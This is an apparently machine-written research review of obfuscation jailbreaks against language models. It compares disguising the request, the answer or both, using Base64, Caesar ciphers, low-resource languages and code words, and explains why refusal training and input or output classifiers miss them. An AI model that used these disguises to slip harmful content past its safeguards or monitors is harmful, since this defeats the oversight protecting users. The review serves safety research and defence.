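# Input-side and output-side obfuscation in language model jailbreaks

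## What is disguised: the request, the answer, or both?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program trained on a very large body of text to reply in writing to written requests. Developers want these models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get an answer anyway. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a system's own user uses the prompt (the text the user sends) to get around restrictions on the model's output.

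Experiments need a more precise definition of a jailbreak. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) consider a prompt P that asks for something the model was trained to avoid. The attacker sends a modified prompt P′ instead, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. If P asks about bombs and the model explains bath bombs, it has neither refused nor complied, and Wei and colleagues label the outcome "unclear". They did not score answers for accuracy, so an on-topic answer could be wrong and still count as a success for the attacker.

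Many jailbreaks use readable text to persuade the model, for instance by giving it a role to play. Obfuscation instead changes the form of the text while keeping its meaning. The user can disguise the request, ask the model to disguise its answer, or do both. To compare these options, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all questions about baking, and a user wants to know how to bake bread.

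### Refusal training and the filters around a model

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent the prompt conveyed. The baking model, trained this way, responds to "How do I bake bread?" with only an apology.

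This method's weakness is that it concentrates on the request. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technically worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused when the same question was put more bluntly. The technical wording alone, without any encoding, was enough to get an answer.

For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of safety training from the request to the answer. Safe-completion training scores each answer for safety s and helpfulness h, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product r = h · s, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward. The scoring models read the prompt as well as the answer. A baking model trained this way might talk about the history of bread and leave out the recipe. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models toward constructive replies, describes a similar shift across the field. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful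 Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) measure the ability to refuse harmful instructions separately from the ability to hold back harmful text. A disguise could defeat either ability without affecting the other.

Developers place separate filters, called classifiers, around the model to label text as acceptable or not. An input classifier reads only the user's request, while an output classifier reads only the model's answer. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes input-level detection as screening the request before the model runs and output-level detection as checking the answer before delivery.

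*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pair, built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Both filters are language models with extra training. At each token (a word or a piece of one), the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. The baking model might get as far as "Mix the flour with" before that happens. The guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held back from training, against 14% for the model alone.

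The usual case for adding filters to a refusal-trained model is that one layer may catch what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, call this defence in depth. They also list places to monitor besides the request and the answer, including the model's internal computations, which a small classifier called an activation probe can read. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly deploy such combinations, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. NIST cautions that detectors may fail in the same places as the models they monitor. If neither the refusal training nor the filter has covered text in some cipher, adding the filter may give little extra protection against it.

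### The four cases

In this section, x is the request and y is the answer, both in plain language. The user sends e(x), where e is the disguise on the request, and the model returns g(y), where g is the disguise on the answer. The letter e follows Maskey and colleagues, who use it for encryption and d for the model's decryption. The two disguises can differ. For example, a user could send a request in cipher and ask for the answer in a different encoding.

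A Caesar cipher with a shift of three replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, so "bake bread" becomes "ednh euhdg". The table shows the baking question and the opening words of an answer in this cipher.

| Case | What the user sends | What the model returns | What the model must do | What the input classifier receives | What the output classifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
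| No disguise | x: "How do I bake bread?" | y: "Mix flour and water" | answer | a plain question | a plain answer |
| Input-side obfuscation | e(x): "Krz gr L ednh euhdg?" | y: "Mix flour and water" | decode, answer | cipher text | a plain answer |
| Output-side obfuscation | x, with an instruction to reply in cipher | g(y): "Pla iorxu dqg zdwhu" | answer, encode | a plain question and the instruction | cipher text |
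| Two-sided obfuscation | e(x), with an instruction to reply in cipher | g(y): "Pla iorxu dqg zdwhu" | decode, answer, encode | cipher text, and perhaps a readable instruction | cipher text |

The user can influence the answer only through the prompt, so every output-side method in the table depends on an instruction that the input classifier also receives. Sharma and colleagues used this by training their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication or otherwise make the answer unintelligible to someone who had not seen the request. In the output-side case, the baking model user's prompt contains both the question about bread and the unusual request for a reply in cipher.

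Going by the table alone, only the two-sided disguise keeps plain text from both filters, since each one-sided disguise leaves one filter plain text to check. The two-sided disguise also requires the most work from the model. If A stands for answering, the input-side case is A(d(e(x))), the output-side case is g(A(x)), and the two-sided case is g(A(d(e(x)))). An error at any step spoils the result. Bad decoding leads the model to answer a different question, and bad encoding makes even a correct answer unreadable.

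These formulas describe the work, but the model need not do it in separate steps. Wei and colleagues think large models probably pick up Base64, a standard way of writing data as text, during their general training and learn to follow instructions in it directly.

Wei and colleagues tested Base64 on the request only, on the answer only, and on both, alongside a control that sent each prompt unchanged. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a jailbreak benchmark, also lists output-only Base64 as a separate method.

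### Kinds of disguise

A Caesar shift is only one option for e and g. Four kinds of disguise recur in the research, and they differ in what a reader needs to undo them.

| Kind | "Bake bread" | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding (Base64) | YmFrZSBicmVhZA== | the public standard |
| Cipher with a key (Caesar) | ednh euhdg | the method and the key, here 3 |
| Low-resource language (Zulu) | bhaka isinkwa | the language |
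| Word substitution | fire bricks | the list of substitutions |

Base64 represents any data as ordinary characters so that computers can pass it along. It turns every three bytes into four characters by a fixed public rule, so anyone who recognises it can decode it. Morse code also follows a fixed public rule, and Maskey and colleagues class it as an encoding, separate from substitution ciphers such as Caesar.

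The key to a Caesar cipher is the size of the shift, and a reader can try all 25 useful shifts. The Vigenère cipher varies the shift along a keyword, which allows far more keys and hides the text better from people, but the model must also be able to decipher it. Maskey and colleagues gave five models released in 2024 harmless texts to decipher, with one worked example for each cipher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 99% of the Caesar texts exactly, GPT-4o 90%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4%. On Vigenère, no model scored above 0.12 on an average of three accuracy measures that run from 0 to 1. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are no guide to what a current one can read. They do show that the range of usable disguises depends on the model, since an attacker gains nothing from a cipher the model cannot undo.

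A low-resource language, such as Zulu, is a human language with little text in the model's training data. Although such a language is not a code, NIST lists translation into a less common language alongside encodings and ciphers. All of them can produce mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of text that its safety training does not cover.

Taxonomies disagree about whether to group low-resource languages with encodings. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of the filters that supervise models, puts them together, while *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy for detecting jailbreaks, separates them. There is good reason to separate them because, as Maskey and colleagues point out, decryption has a single correct result, which a researcher can check letter by letter, whereas the correctness of a translation is partly a matter of judgement. Decrypting an encrypted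 request recovers it exactly, but translating a request into another language and back recovers it only roughly, and some of the meaning may be lost before the model begins to answer.

Word substitution leaves text that looks ordinary. NIST gives the example of writing "pilfer" for "steal", which most readers would understand. Arbitrary substitutions are harder to recognize, as when a user tells the baking model to write "brick" for bread, "sand" for flour, "kiln" for oven and "fire" for bake. In tests that Anthropic describes, some attackers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and others used metaphors and riddles for the same purpose.

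### Answers that make sense only beside the request

The output classifier guarding the baking model might receive this: "Mix sand and water, shape the brick, let it rest, and put it in the kiln." Read literally, the sentence describes how to make bricks and doesn't mention baking.

Had the model written its recipe in Base64, the classifier would have received gibberish, but gibberish that contains everything a reader needs. The inverse of g is public. Anyone who recognises the format can apply it and recover y without knowing what the question was. (Whether a particular filter is able to do so is a separate matter. A filter that never learned Base64 gets nothing from it.)

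With word substitution, g depends on a list k that the user sets in the request, so the answer is better written g_k(y). The sentence about bricks is a bread recipe under one list, but is about bricks if the list is empty. The output classifier never receives the request, so it cannot distinguish the two readings. This disguise is input-dependent, meaning that only someone who has also seen the request can recover the answer's real meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes disguised outputs that make no sense without the input from those, such as Base64, that a reader can understand alone. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, so it has access to k.

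The distinction is one of degree. A Caesar key may appear only in the request, yet a reader can do without it by trying 25 shifts. A cipher that swaps each letter for another at random has far too many keys to try, but a long text can still be deciphered from its letter frequencies, because the most common symbol probably stands for "e". Letter frequencies don't help with word substitution, since the letters and grammar are those of normal English. Even so, the subject can show through, and a more detailed answer has more chances to include something that doesn't fit its cover story. A recipe that keeps bricks in the kiln for half an hour at 230 degrees would puzzle anyone who has fired a kiln, and a suspicious reader might work out the rest.

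### Where the terms stop

Splitting a request into fragments is an input-side method. The user breaks "bake bread" into pieces that mean little separately and has the model join them. Wei and colleagues count this as a way of obfuscating a prompt, and NIST classes it as a transformation of words. The answer may still be in plain language. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a two-sided attack, in which attackers scattered a question through a piece of code and, where an output classifier screened the reply, had the model disguise it.

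Disguising the question is input-side obfuscation even when the model does the disguising. For example, one method listed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* prompts the model to obfuscate the question in a form that the model can decode later.

An unusual format alone does not obfuscate the output. Wei and colleagues mention answers in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, as something safety training may fail to cover, but they treat this separately from obfuscation. A bread recipe in JSON still contains the words "flour" and "oven", which an output classifier can read.

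Rephrasing is harder to classify. *Guarding the Guardrails* counts rewording a prompt while preserving its intent as a form of obfuscation. By that definition, o3's question about pyrotechnics would count, and so would a large share of all jailbreaks. The narrower definition, in which a reader has to decode, translate, reassemble or look something up, allows a clearer comparison between input-side and output-side obfuscation.

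*WordGame* (2024), a paper on attacking models, uses "response obfuscation" in a second sense, to mean putting harmless material before the harmful answer. The baking model would write a paragraph about a word puzzle and then give the bread recipe in ordinary English. That may well affect whether the model refuses, but the output classifier still receives the recipe word for word. Because there is no g to undo, a success rate for this method is not evidence about output-side obfuscation.

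## Why does safety training miss each kind of disguise?

To refuse a question about bread, the baking model has to recognize that the question is about baking and then begin its answer with an apology instead of a recipe. Disguising the request mainly makes it harder for the model to recognize the topic, while disguising the answer leaves the question readable but makes the apology less likely.

Some evidence suggests that models separate these two steps, detecting harm and refusing, internally. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the internal states of three open models with seven to eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At the last token of the user's instruction, the states grouped mostly by whether the instruction was harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they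 grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. At the earlier position, harmful instructions that a model accepted still fell mostly in the harmful group. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. Zhao and colleagues did not test ciphers or translations, so their result shows only that the two steps can operate separately.

### Readable to the model, unfamiliar to its safety training

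Wei and colleagues attribute mismatched generalization, the input-side failure, to safety training covering a narrower range of text than pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large and varied body of text that includes Base64 strings and some Zulu. It then learns to follow instructions, and this skill extends to kinds of text that the instruction training barely covered. They think safety training probably contains no requests as unnatural as Base64. Given such a prompt, "the model responds, but without safety considerations."

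Suppose the baking model's developer has shown it thousands of English questions about bread, each paired with an apology. None of them contained the string YmFrZSBicmVhZA==. The model can still decode the string as "bake bread" because it learned Base64 elsewhere, but its refusal training never linked the string to an apology.

Wei and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis. They had no access to the training data or internals of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the strongest models they tested. They supported the hypothesis indirectly, by showing that attacks designed on this principle worked.

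### The ability threshold

Mismatched generalization occurs only when the model can read the disguise. When Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo in Base64 and asked for answers in Base64, 91% of the outcomes were "unclear", meaning neither a refusal nor an on-topic answer. A harmless control request also failed, so the model evidently could not follow the encoding. GPT-4 produced no unclear outcomes in the same test and sometimes complied, so the weakness appeared with the stronger model.

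A similar threshold applies to writing. With a plain request and an answer in Base64, 91% of GPT-3.5's outcomes were again unclear.

GPT-4 had trouble with ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13. Its outcomes were unclear 62% of the time, and Wei and colleagues suggested that a successor might handle the cipher. Small open models still cannot decode some encodings. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of its models could decode ROT13 and that Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64. Two larger Qwen2.5 models remained in the Base64 test, but only about a fifth of their responses to 150 harmful prompts scored above 0.3 for harmfulness.

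A model can look safe because it cannot read a request. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent Mistral-7B harmful and harmless requests written in mathematical bold letters. The model could not read the letters at all, and it refused every request. A low attack success rate on a weak model may likewise mean that the model could not read the requests.

Wei and colleagues saw no guarantee that models that get better at reading a disguise also get better at noticing harm in it, since a larger model gains new abilities whether or not anyone extends its safety training to match. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) made a related prediction in advance, that the set of disguises hiding harm from an activation probe would shrink steadily as models grew, but a test at three model sizes contradicted it. This result is only a weak reason to doubt that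 the two abilities improve together, because Kwon calls the work exploratory and the results for individual disguises do not compare well across models.

### Does the refusal signal survive translation?

Languages provide the best internal evidence for the input-side account. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. For each language they averaged a model's internal states over the harmful prompts and over the harmless ones, and subtracted:

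r = (mean state on harmful prompts) − (mean state on harmless prompts)

The result r is a refusal direction. Removing the component of the model's states that lies along r makes the model comply, and adding r makes it refuse. Wang and colleagues found that the direction computed from English worked in every language they tried. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests, removing the English direction raised the rate to 87%.

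Languages largely share the machinery for refusing, yet changing the language still helps an attacker. Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to an earlier step. Outside English, the models' states for harmful and harmless prompts often lie close together, so a harmful prompt produces only a weak signal along the refusal direction. In the baking model, the states for a Zulu question about bread and a Zulu question about gardening would be close together, and the model would answer both.

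Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that set. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A higher separation score in the table means that harmful and harmless prompts fall more cleanly into two groups. The last column gives the share of harmful requests the model still answered after Ivanova added the English refusal direction to its states.

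| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation score | Not refused after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |

Poor separation and weak refusal go together, although Tajik and Bashkir swap places between the two rankings. The last column shows that supplying the refusal signal from outside restored refusal for more than half of the Tajik and Bashkir requests, so the model was able to refuse them but mostly lacked the trigger. Mismatched generalization predicts this, but it does not explain why about four requests in ten still got through. Directions computed from Tajik or Bashkir prompts had little reliable effect on any language, including their own, perhaps because the difference between the two kinds of prompt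 is noisy when the model barely separates them.

Ivanova's results come from one model, and counting every non-refusal as a safety failure overstates how often attacks succeed. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse 24% of harmful requests, but the attack success rate was 16%.

### Encodings give a more mixed picture

Zhang and colleagues found a model that refused both harmful and harmless encoded requests. A model should treat the two alike if encoding simply hides the harm, but under mismatched generalization we would expect it to answer them.

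They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and measured the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. When the requests were written in look-alike characters, it refused 99% of each, and the gap fell to zero. A test that used only harmful requests would give the model an excellent score because it would miss the refusals of harmless ones.

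Much of Llama's reaction came from the wording around the encoded text rather than the changed characters. Encoded prompts usually include a statement that the text is encoded and a request to work with it in that form. When Zhang and colleagues put that wording around ordinary text, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. The wording made almost no difference on Qwen2.5-7B. The changed characters reduced Qwen's harm gap from 0.81 to 0.61, but it could still tell many harmful requests from harmless ones.

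Zhang and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through successive stages of post-training. Its harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 on text written in look-alike characters. Ordinary training improved both by almost the same amount, so the look-alike text stayed about 0.35 behind. Safety training therefore does cover some encodings, but less well than it covers plain text.

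It is still unclear whether an encoding erases the information that a request is harmful or leaves it in the model unused. Zhang and colleagues tried to settle this with a probe, but withdrew the result after finding that they had scored the probe on the same items used to fit it. Kwon found that the harm reading survived role-play but collapsed under Base64, Morse code and reversed text. However, the models could not decode those encodings, so they could not have recognized the harm. A more informative test would use a model that reads the cipher well and still answers the request. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) comes close by running probes on enciphered input in models fine-tuned on ciphers, but it tests the probes as monitors. The evidence favours a failure to recognize harm as the explanation for translation, but for ciphers this remains a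 plausible guess.

### Refusal as a habit of opening words

In the output-side case, the baking model receives "How do I bake bread?" in plain English, which its safety training covers thoroughly, but the answer has to begin in an unusual way.

Refusals usually begin with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base model, which had no safety training. Starting its answers with "I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 16.4%, and starting them with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. A model trained on a great deal of ordinary text is already likely to continue such an opening as a refusal. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect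 by changing the first few words of a response.

Qi and colleagues found that it does roughly that. Comparing safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token along harmful answers, they saw large differences in the predicted words at the start and much smaller ones later. The probability of a whole answer shows why this passes for safety. For the opening of the bread recipe,

P("Mix flour and water") = P("Mix") × P("flour and water", given "Mix")

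where both probabilities also depend on the question. Pushing the first factor close to zero makes the whole product close to zero, even if the second factor stays where it was. The model almost never gives the recipe, but it has learned nothing about stopping once "Mix" is on the page.

Qi and colleagues attribute training's failure to change the second factor to the examples it uses. People who write example answers for training do not write half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded or penalized for answers it generates itself, and once it has learned to open with an apology, it rarely generates a harmful middle that could be penalized.

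Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training pushes on the score of each word in an example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable, so p is high and the push is small. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives every later word a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the later word probabilities (how strongly they respond to a change in the parameters) stays below a constant times √(2ε). Real text is less predictable than the theorem assumes. In their measurements on two Llama models, p rose steeply after the opening words and settled around 0.5, which would weaken the push on later words without removing it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also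 treats safety training as unfinished in the later part of the answer.

If the user asks for the answer in a Caesar cipher, the recipe begins with "Pla" instead of "Mix", the word whose probability safety training lowered. The model could still apologize in cipher, where "I'm sorry" becomes "L'p vruub", but training never made that string a likely way to begin. If the model follows the format instruction, the plain-English refusal it learned in training doesn't fit from the first token, and after writing "Pla" it will probably continue the recipe.

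Wei and colleagues found early on that encoding the answer as well as the request made their Base64 attack much stronger, although the encoded request mattered more. They inferred that the "partially decoded prefix guides refusal behavior", meaning that whether the model refuses depends partly on what it has already written. They describe a similar effect in attacks that forbid the usual phrases of a refusal, and attribute it to competing objectives, because training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. An instruction to answer in cipher creates the same conflict, though the model can also resolve it safely by ignoring the format and apologizing in English.

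### Recognition intact, refusal lost

Kwon's main experiments demonstrate the output-side failure by fixing the opening words of each answer as agreement. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe reading the model's state at the end of the request scored the requests the model now answered as just as harmful as those it had refused before. This is partly true by construction, because the model computes that state before the answer begins. The result still shows that a strong harm signal was present but did not produce a refusal.

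Kwon then artificially strengthened the harm signal at different points in the answer. Strengthening it over the first half of a short window at the start brought refusals back to 42%, but strengthening it over the second half brought them back to only 6%, even at double strength. A base model without safety training depended on the opening words in much the same way, which suggests that most of the effect comes from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began.

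In Tajik and Bashkir, the model separates harmful from harmless requests poorly, and supplying a refusal signal helps. When the opening of the answer is fixed, the model recognizes the request as harmful, but the early words of the answer lead it to comply anyway. These patterns support separate explanations for input-side and output-side obfuscation. The support for the output side is less direct because Qi, Lyu and Kwon all worked with answers in plain language. Their results and the remark by Wei and colleagues suggest but do not directly show that a cipher acts like any other unusual opening.

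Further training can weaken this habit. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples that begin as a harmful answer and turn into a refusal partway. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. The model may also have more information about harm late in an answer than its behaviour suggests. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), inserting the formatting tokens that normally open a reply into the middle of one exposes a clear harm signal that barely appears in the ordinary words around them.

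*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Deeper training, with examples that break off a recipe in English, teaches the model to stop in English, but it might not stop halfway through a recipe in cipher, such as "Pla iorxu dqg zdwhu". That depends on how far the training generalizes, as it does with input-side obfuscation.

### Two safety dimensions, measured by deciphering

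Maskey and colleagues tried to measure the two sides separately, calling them "instruction refusal" and "generation safety". They had five models decipher 78 harmless texts for each cipher, along with 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmful responses. The nine ciphers and encodings ranged from Caesar and Morse to the modern encryption methods RSA and AES. They took a drop in accuracy from harmless to harmful text as a sign that a safety mechanism was at work.

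Most of the nine ciphers were too hard for every model, so the safety comparison uses only the four that Maskey and colleagues class as easy: Caesar, Morse, Atbash (which reverses the alphabet) and Bacon's cipher (which spells each letter in two symbols). The figures are the average shares of texts deciphered exactly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large deciphered too few texts for a drop to mean much.

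| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Claude's accuracy fell substantially on both kinds of harmful text, while GPT-4o's barely changed. No model could read Bacon's cipher, which lowers every average. Without it, Claude scored about 0.95 on harmless text and about 0.61 and 0.68 on the two harmful kinds. GPT-4o's small drop on harmful responses comes entirely from Atbash, which it read poorly even when the text was harmless. In Caesar and Morse, it deciphered harmful responses slightly more accurately than harmless texts.

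Not every drop in accuracy comes from refusals. On harmful instructions in Caesar, Claude's exact-match score fell from 0.99 to 0.64, and a looser score for overlapping wording fell just as far, from 1.00 to 0.65. About a third of the texts must have been missing altogether, as they would be if Claude had refused. That counts against a strict reading of mismatched generalization, because Claude seems to have noticed harm through the cipher fairly often. In Atbash, the exact-match score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 but the looser score only from 0.98 to 0.89, which looks more like small mistakes. Maskey and colleagues interpret these near misses as partial suppression, but ordinary deciphering errors would look the same, and the harmless texts were not matched to the harmful ones in topic or length.

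The main limitation for comparing disguises is that both tests have the model read cipher and write plain English. The baking model would have to turn "Krz gr L ednh euhdg?" into "How do I bake bread?" and "Pla iorxu dqg zdwhu" into "Mix flour and water". GPT-4o's result on harmful responses shows how readily it wrote harmful text in plain English when the source was in cipher. A test of output-side obfuscation would have to ask a plain question about bread and have the model write its answer in cipher.

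## Which disguise does more to get past a model's refusal?

Wei and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on this question in 2023, using Base64. Neither disguise did much on its own, but the two together got past refusal far more often. The experiment also included plain questions with encoded answers, a case missing from the deciphering tests.

### The Base64 experiment

Wei and colleagues used 32 harmful prompts. Half were the complete set of harmful examples that OpenAI used to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report. The rest came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. The models' safety training had drawn on examples like these, so the prompts were a fairly hard test for the jailbreaks. Each model received every version of every prompt at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token.

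The researchers labelled the answers by hand because many came back encoded and some contained encoding errors. An answer counted as a success only if it was both harmful and on topic. The table leaves out unclear outcomes. The paper gives rates, and multiplying each by 32 gives the number of prompts.

| Version | GPT-4, harmful answers | GPT-4, refusals | Claude v1.3, harmful answers | Claude v1.3, refusals |
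|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 1 (0.03) | 30 | 0 (0.00) | 32 |
| Request in Base64 | 3 (0.09) | 28 | 0 (0.00) | 31 |
| Answer in Base64 | 2 (0.06) | 30 | 1 (0.03) | 30 |
| Both in Base64 | 11 (0.34) | 21 | 12 (0.38) | 18 |
| Request in Base64, no instructions | 5 (0.16) | 26 | 1 (0.03) | 30 |

Encoding only the input or only the output changed both models' behavior little, while encoding both produced harmful answers to about a third of the prompts. Both models still refused more than half.

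### Did the encoded request matter more?

Encoding the request and encoding the answer each succeeded 3 times out of 64 across GPT-4 and Claude. The encoded request succeeded on three prompts on GPT-4 and none on Claude, while the encoded answer succeeded on two and one. These counts don't support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that encoding the request was more important than encoding the answer.

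Another way to measure each disguise's importance is to start from the two-sided attack and remove one. Without the encoded request, the attack succeeds 9 fewer times on GPT-4 and 11 fewer times on Claude. Without the encoded answer, it succeeds 8 fewer times on GPT-4 and 12 fewer times on Claude. Either removal means 20 fewer successes in total, so this comparison is also a tie.

A difference of one prompt is also within the variation the experiment showed. After the initial runs on the GPT models, Wei and colleagues found a typo in the prompt for the encoded-answer version. They fixed it and repeated all the Base64 versions on those models, and the number of successes changed by at most one for each. A change of one in either count could turn GPT-4's three successes against two into a tie. Such changes are possible even at temperature zero, since *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* notes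 that GPT-4's answers still varied between runs at that setting.

The small sample is a bigger problem. If we treat the 32 prompts as a random sample of harmful requests, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 2% to 25% for three successes and 1% to 21% for two. If the true rates were 3 in 32 and 2 in 32, an experiment that gave each version its own prompts would need roughly 1,150 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

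The last row of the table gives some evidence that encoding the request does more. In this version, the user sends the Base64 string with no surrounding text, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to five of the 32 prompts, compared with two when the answer was encoded. That difference is weak evidence with so few prompts, and on Claude both versions scored one. The two versions also differ in more than which side is disguised, because the Base64-only version has no instructions. A model that receives only a Base64 string might reply in Base64, so that both sides are encoded, and the published rates do not show how often that happened.

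There were five successes without instructions and three with them. Announcing the encoding might make a refusal more likely, as Zhang and colleagues found on Llama-3.1-8B, but here, too, the difference is only two prompts.

### The combination is stronger than its parts

The evidence that the two disguises reinforce each other is much better. Even if the encoded request and the encoded answer had succeeded on entirely different prompts, together they would have covered only five prompts on GPT-4 and one on Claude. The two-sided attack succeeded on 11 prompts on GPT-4 and 12 on Claude, so at least 6 of its successes on GPT-4 and 11 on Claude were on prompts where both one-sided versions failed.

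Using both disguises also succeeds more often than their separate effects would predict. GPT-4 gave one harmful answer with no disguise. Encoding only the request added two, and encoding only the answer added one. If the effects simply added, we would expect four harmful answers from encoding both, but there were 11. On Claude we would expect one, but there were 12.

Wei and colleagues don't report a significance test for these comparisons, but the counts allow a rough one. Because all versions used the same prompts, a sign test can compare two versions on just the prompts where one succeeded and the other failed. If the two were equally strong, each would be equally likely to succeed on any of those prompts. On Claude, the two-sided attack succeeded on 12 prompts where the encoded request failed, and the reverse never happened. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000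 experiments. On GPT-4, the rates don't show how many successes the two versions shared, so the split could be anywhere from eight to none to eleven to three. The probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is between 0.8% and 5.7%. The interaction is clear on Claude and likely on GPT-4.

One published transcript suggests why encoding only the request is so weak. GPT-4 received a request in Base64, wrote it out in English and then refused it in English. The baking model could likewise write "The message asks how to bake bread" and then apologize. An instruction to reply in Base64 removes both the plain restatement and the familiar opening of a refusal. This fits the account in which encoding the request hides the topic and encoding the reply displaces the apology, but a single transcript isn't enough to confirm it.

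Wei and colleagues also asked each model one easy, harmless question in all five versions, to check that it could still answer. GPT-4 answered correctly every time. Claude failed only when both sides were in Base64, the version that was best at avoiding its refusals and produced its 12 harmful answers. One question is weak evidence, and Claude could evidently write enough Base64 for the researchers to recognize harmful content in it. But the success counts don't measure accuracy, so they don't show whether those 12 answers were correct.

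### Disguises on the same side differ widely

The same experiment also tested several disguises besides Base64. These were applied only to the request, and the answers were in ordinary language.

| Disguise on the request | GPT-4, harmful answers out of 32 | Claude v1.3, harmful answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Base64, with instructions | 3 | 0 |
| Letters swapped for similar-looking symbols | 3 | 0 |
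| Vowels removed | 5 | 2 |
| ROT13 | 5 | 1 |
| A disguise that the model itself devised | 7 | 4 |
| Sensitive phrases split into fragments | 11 | 19 |

Splitting the sensitive phrases, an input-side method, matched two-sided Base64 on GPT-4 and beat it on Claude. Results for input-side methods ranged from 3 to 11 prompts on one model and from 0 to 19 on the other, while encoding the request and encoding the answer differed by only one prompt. The choice of disguise evidently matters more than which side it is applied to.

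We can't say whether output-side disguises vary as much, because Wei and colleagues tested only one. A plain question with its answer in some other form might have done much better than Base64's two prompts and one. A fair comparison would test several disguises, each on the request alone, the answer alone and both.

### Later tests of the answer side

Nobody appears to have repeated the full four-way comparison on a leading model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest later experiment, in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025), varied the cipher on the request and whether the answer had to be in a Caesar cipher. Among questions that the models deciphered correctly, requiring an answer in cipher nearly doubled the attacks' success rate, whether they used one message or several. Across all questions, including those the models failed to decipher, the requirement made no notable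 difference.

These two findings fit together if the extra task made deciphering harder. Let u be the share of questions the model deciphers and s the share of those for which the attack succeeds. If an attack can't succeed on a question the model has misread, then

overall success rate = u × s

If s nearly doubles and the overall rate stays the same, u must have fallen by nearly half. For example, suppose the baking model receives 100 questions in cipher. When asked for plain answers, it deciphers 60 of them and gives a recipe for 15, so s is 25%. When asked for answers in cipher, it deciphers only 30 but still gives 15 recipes, so s is 50%.

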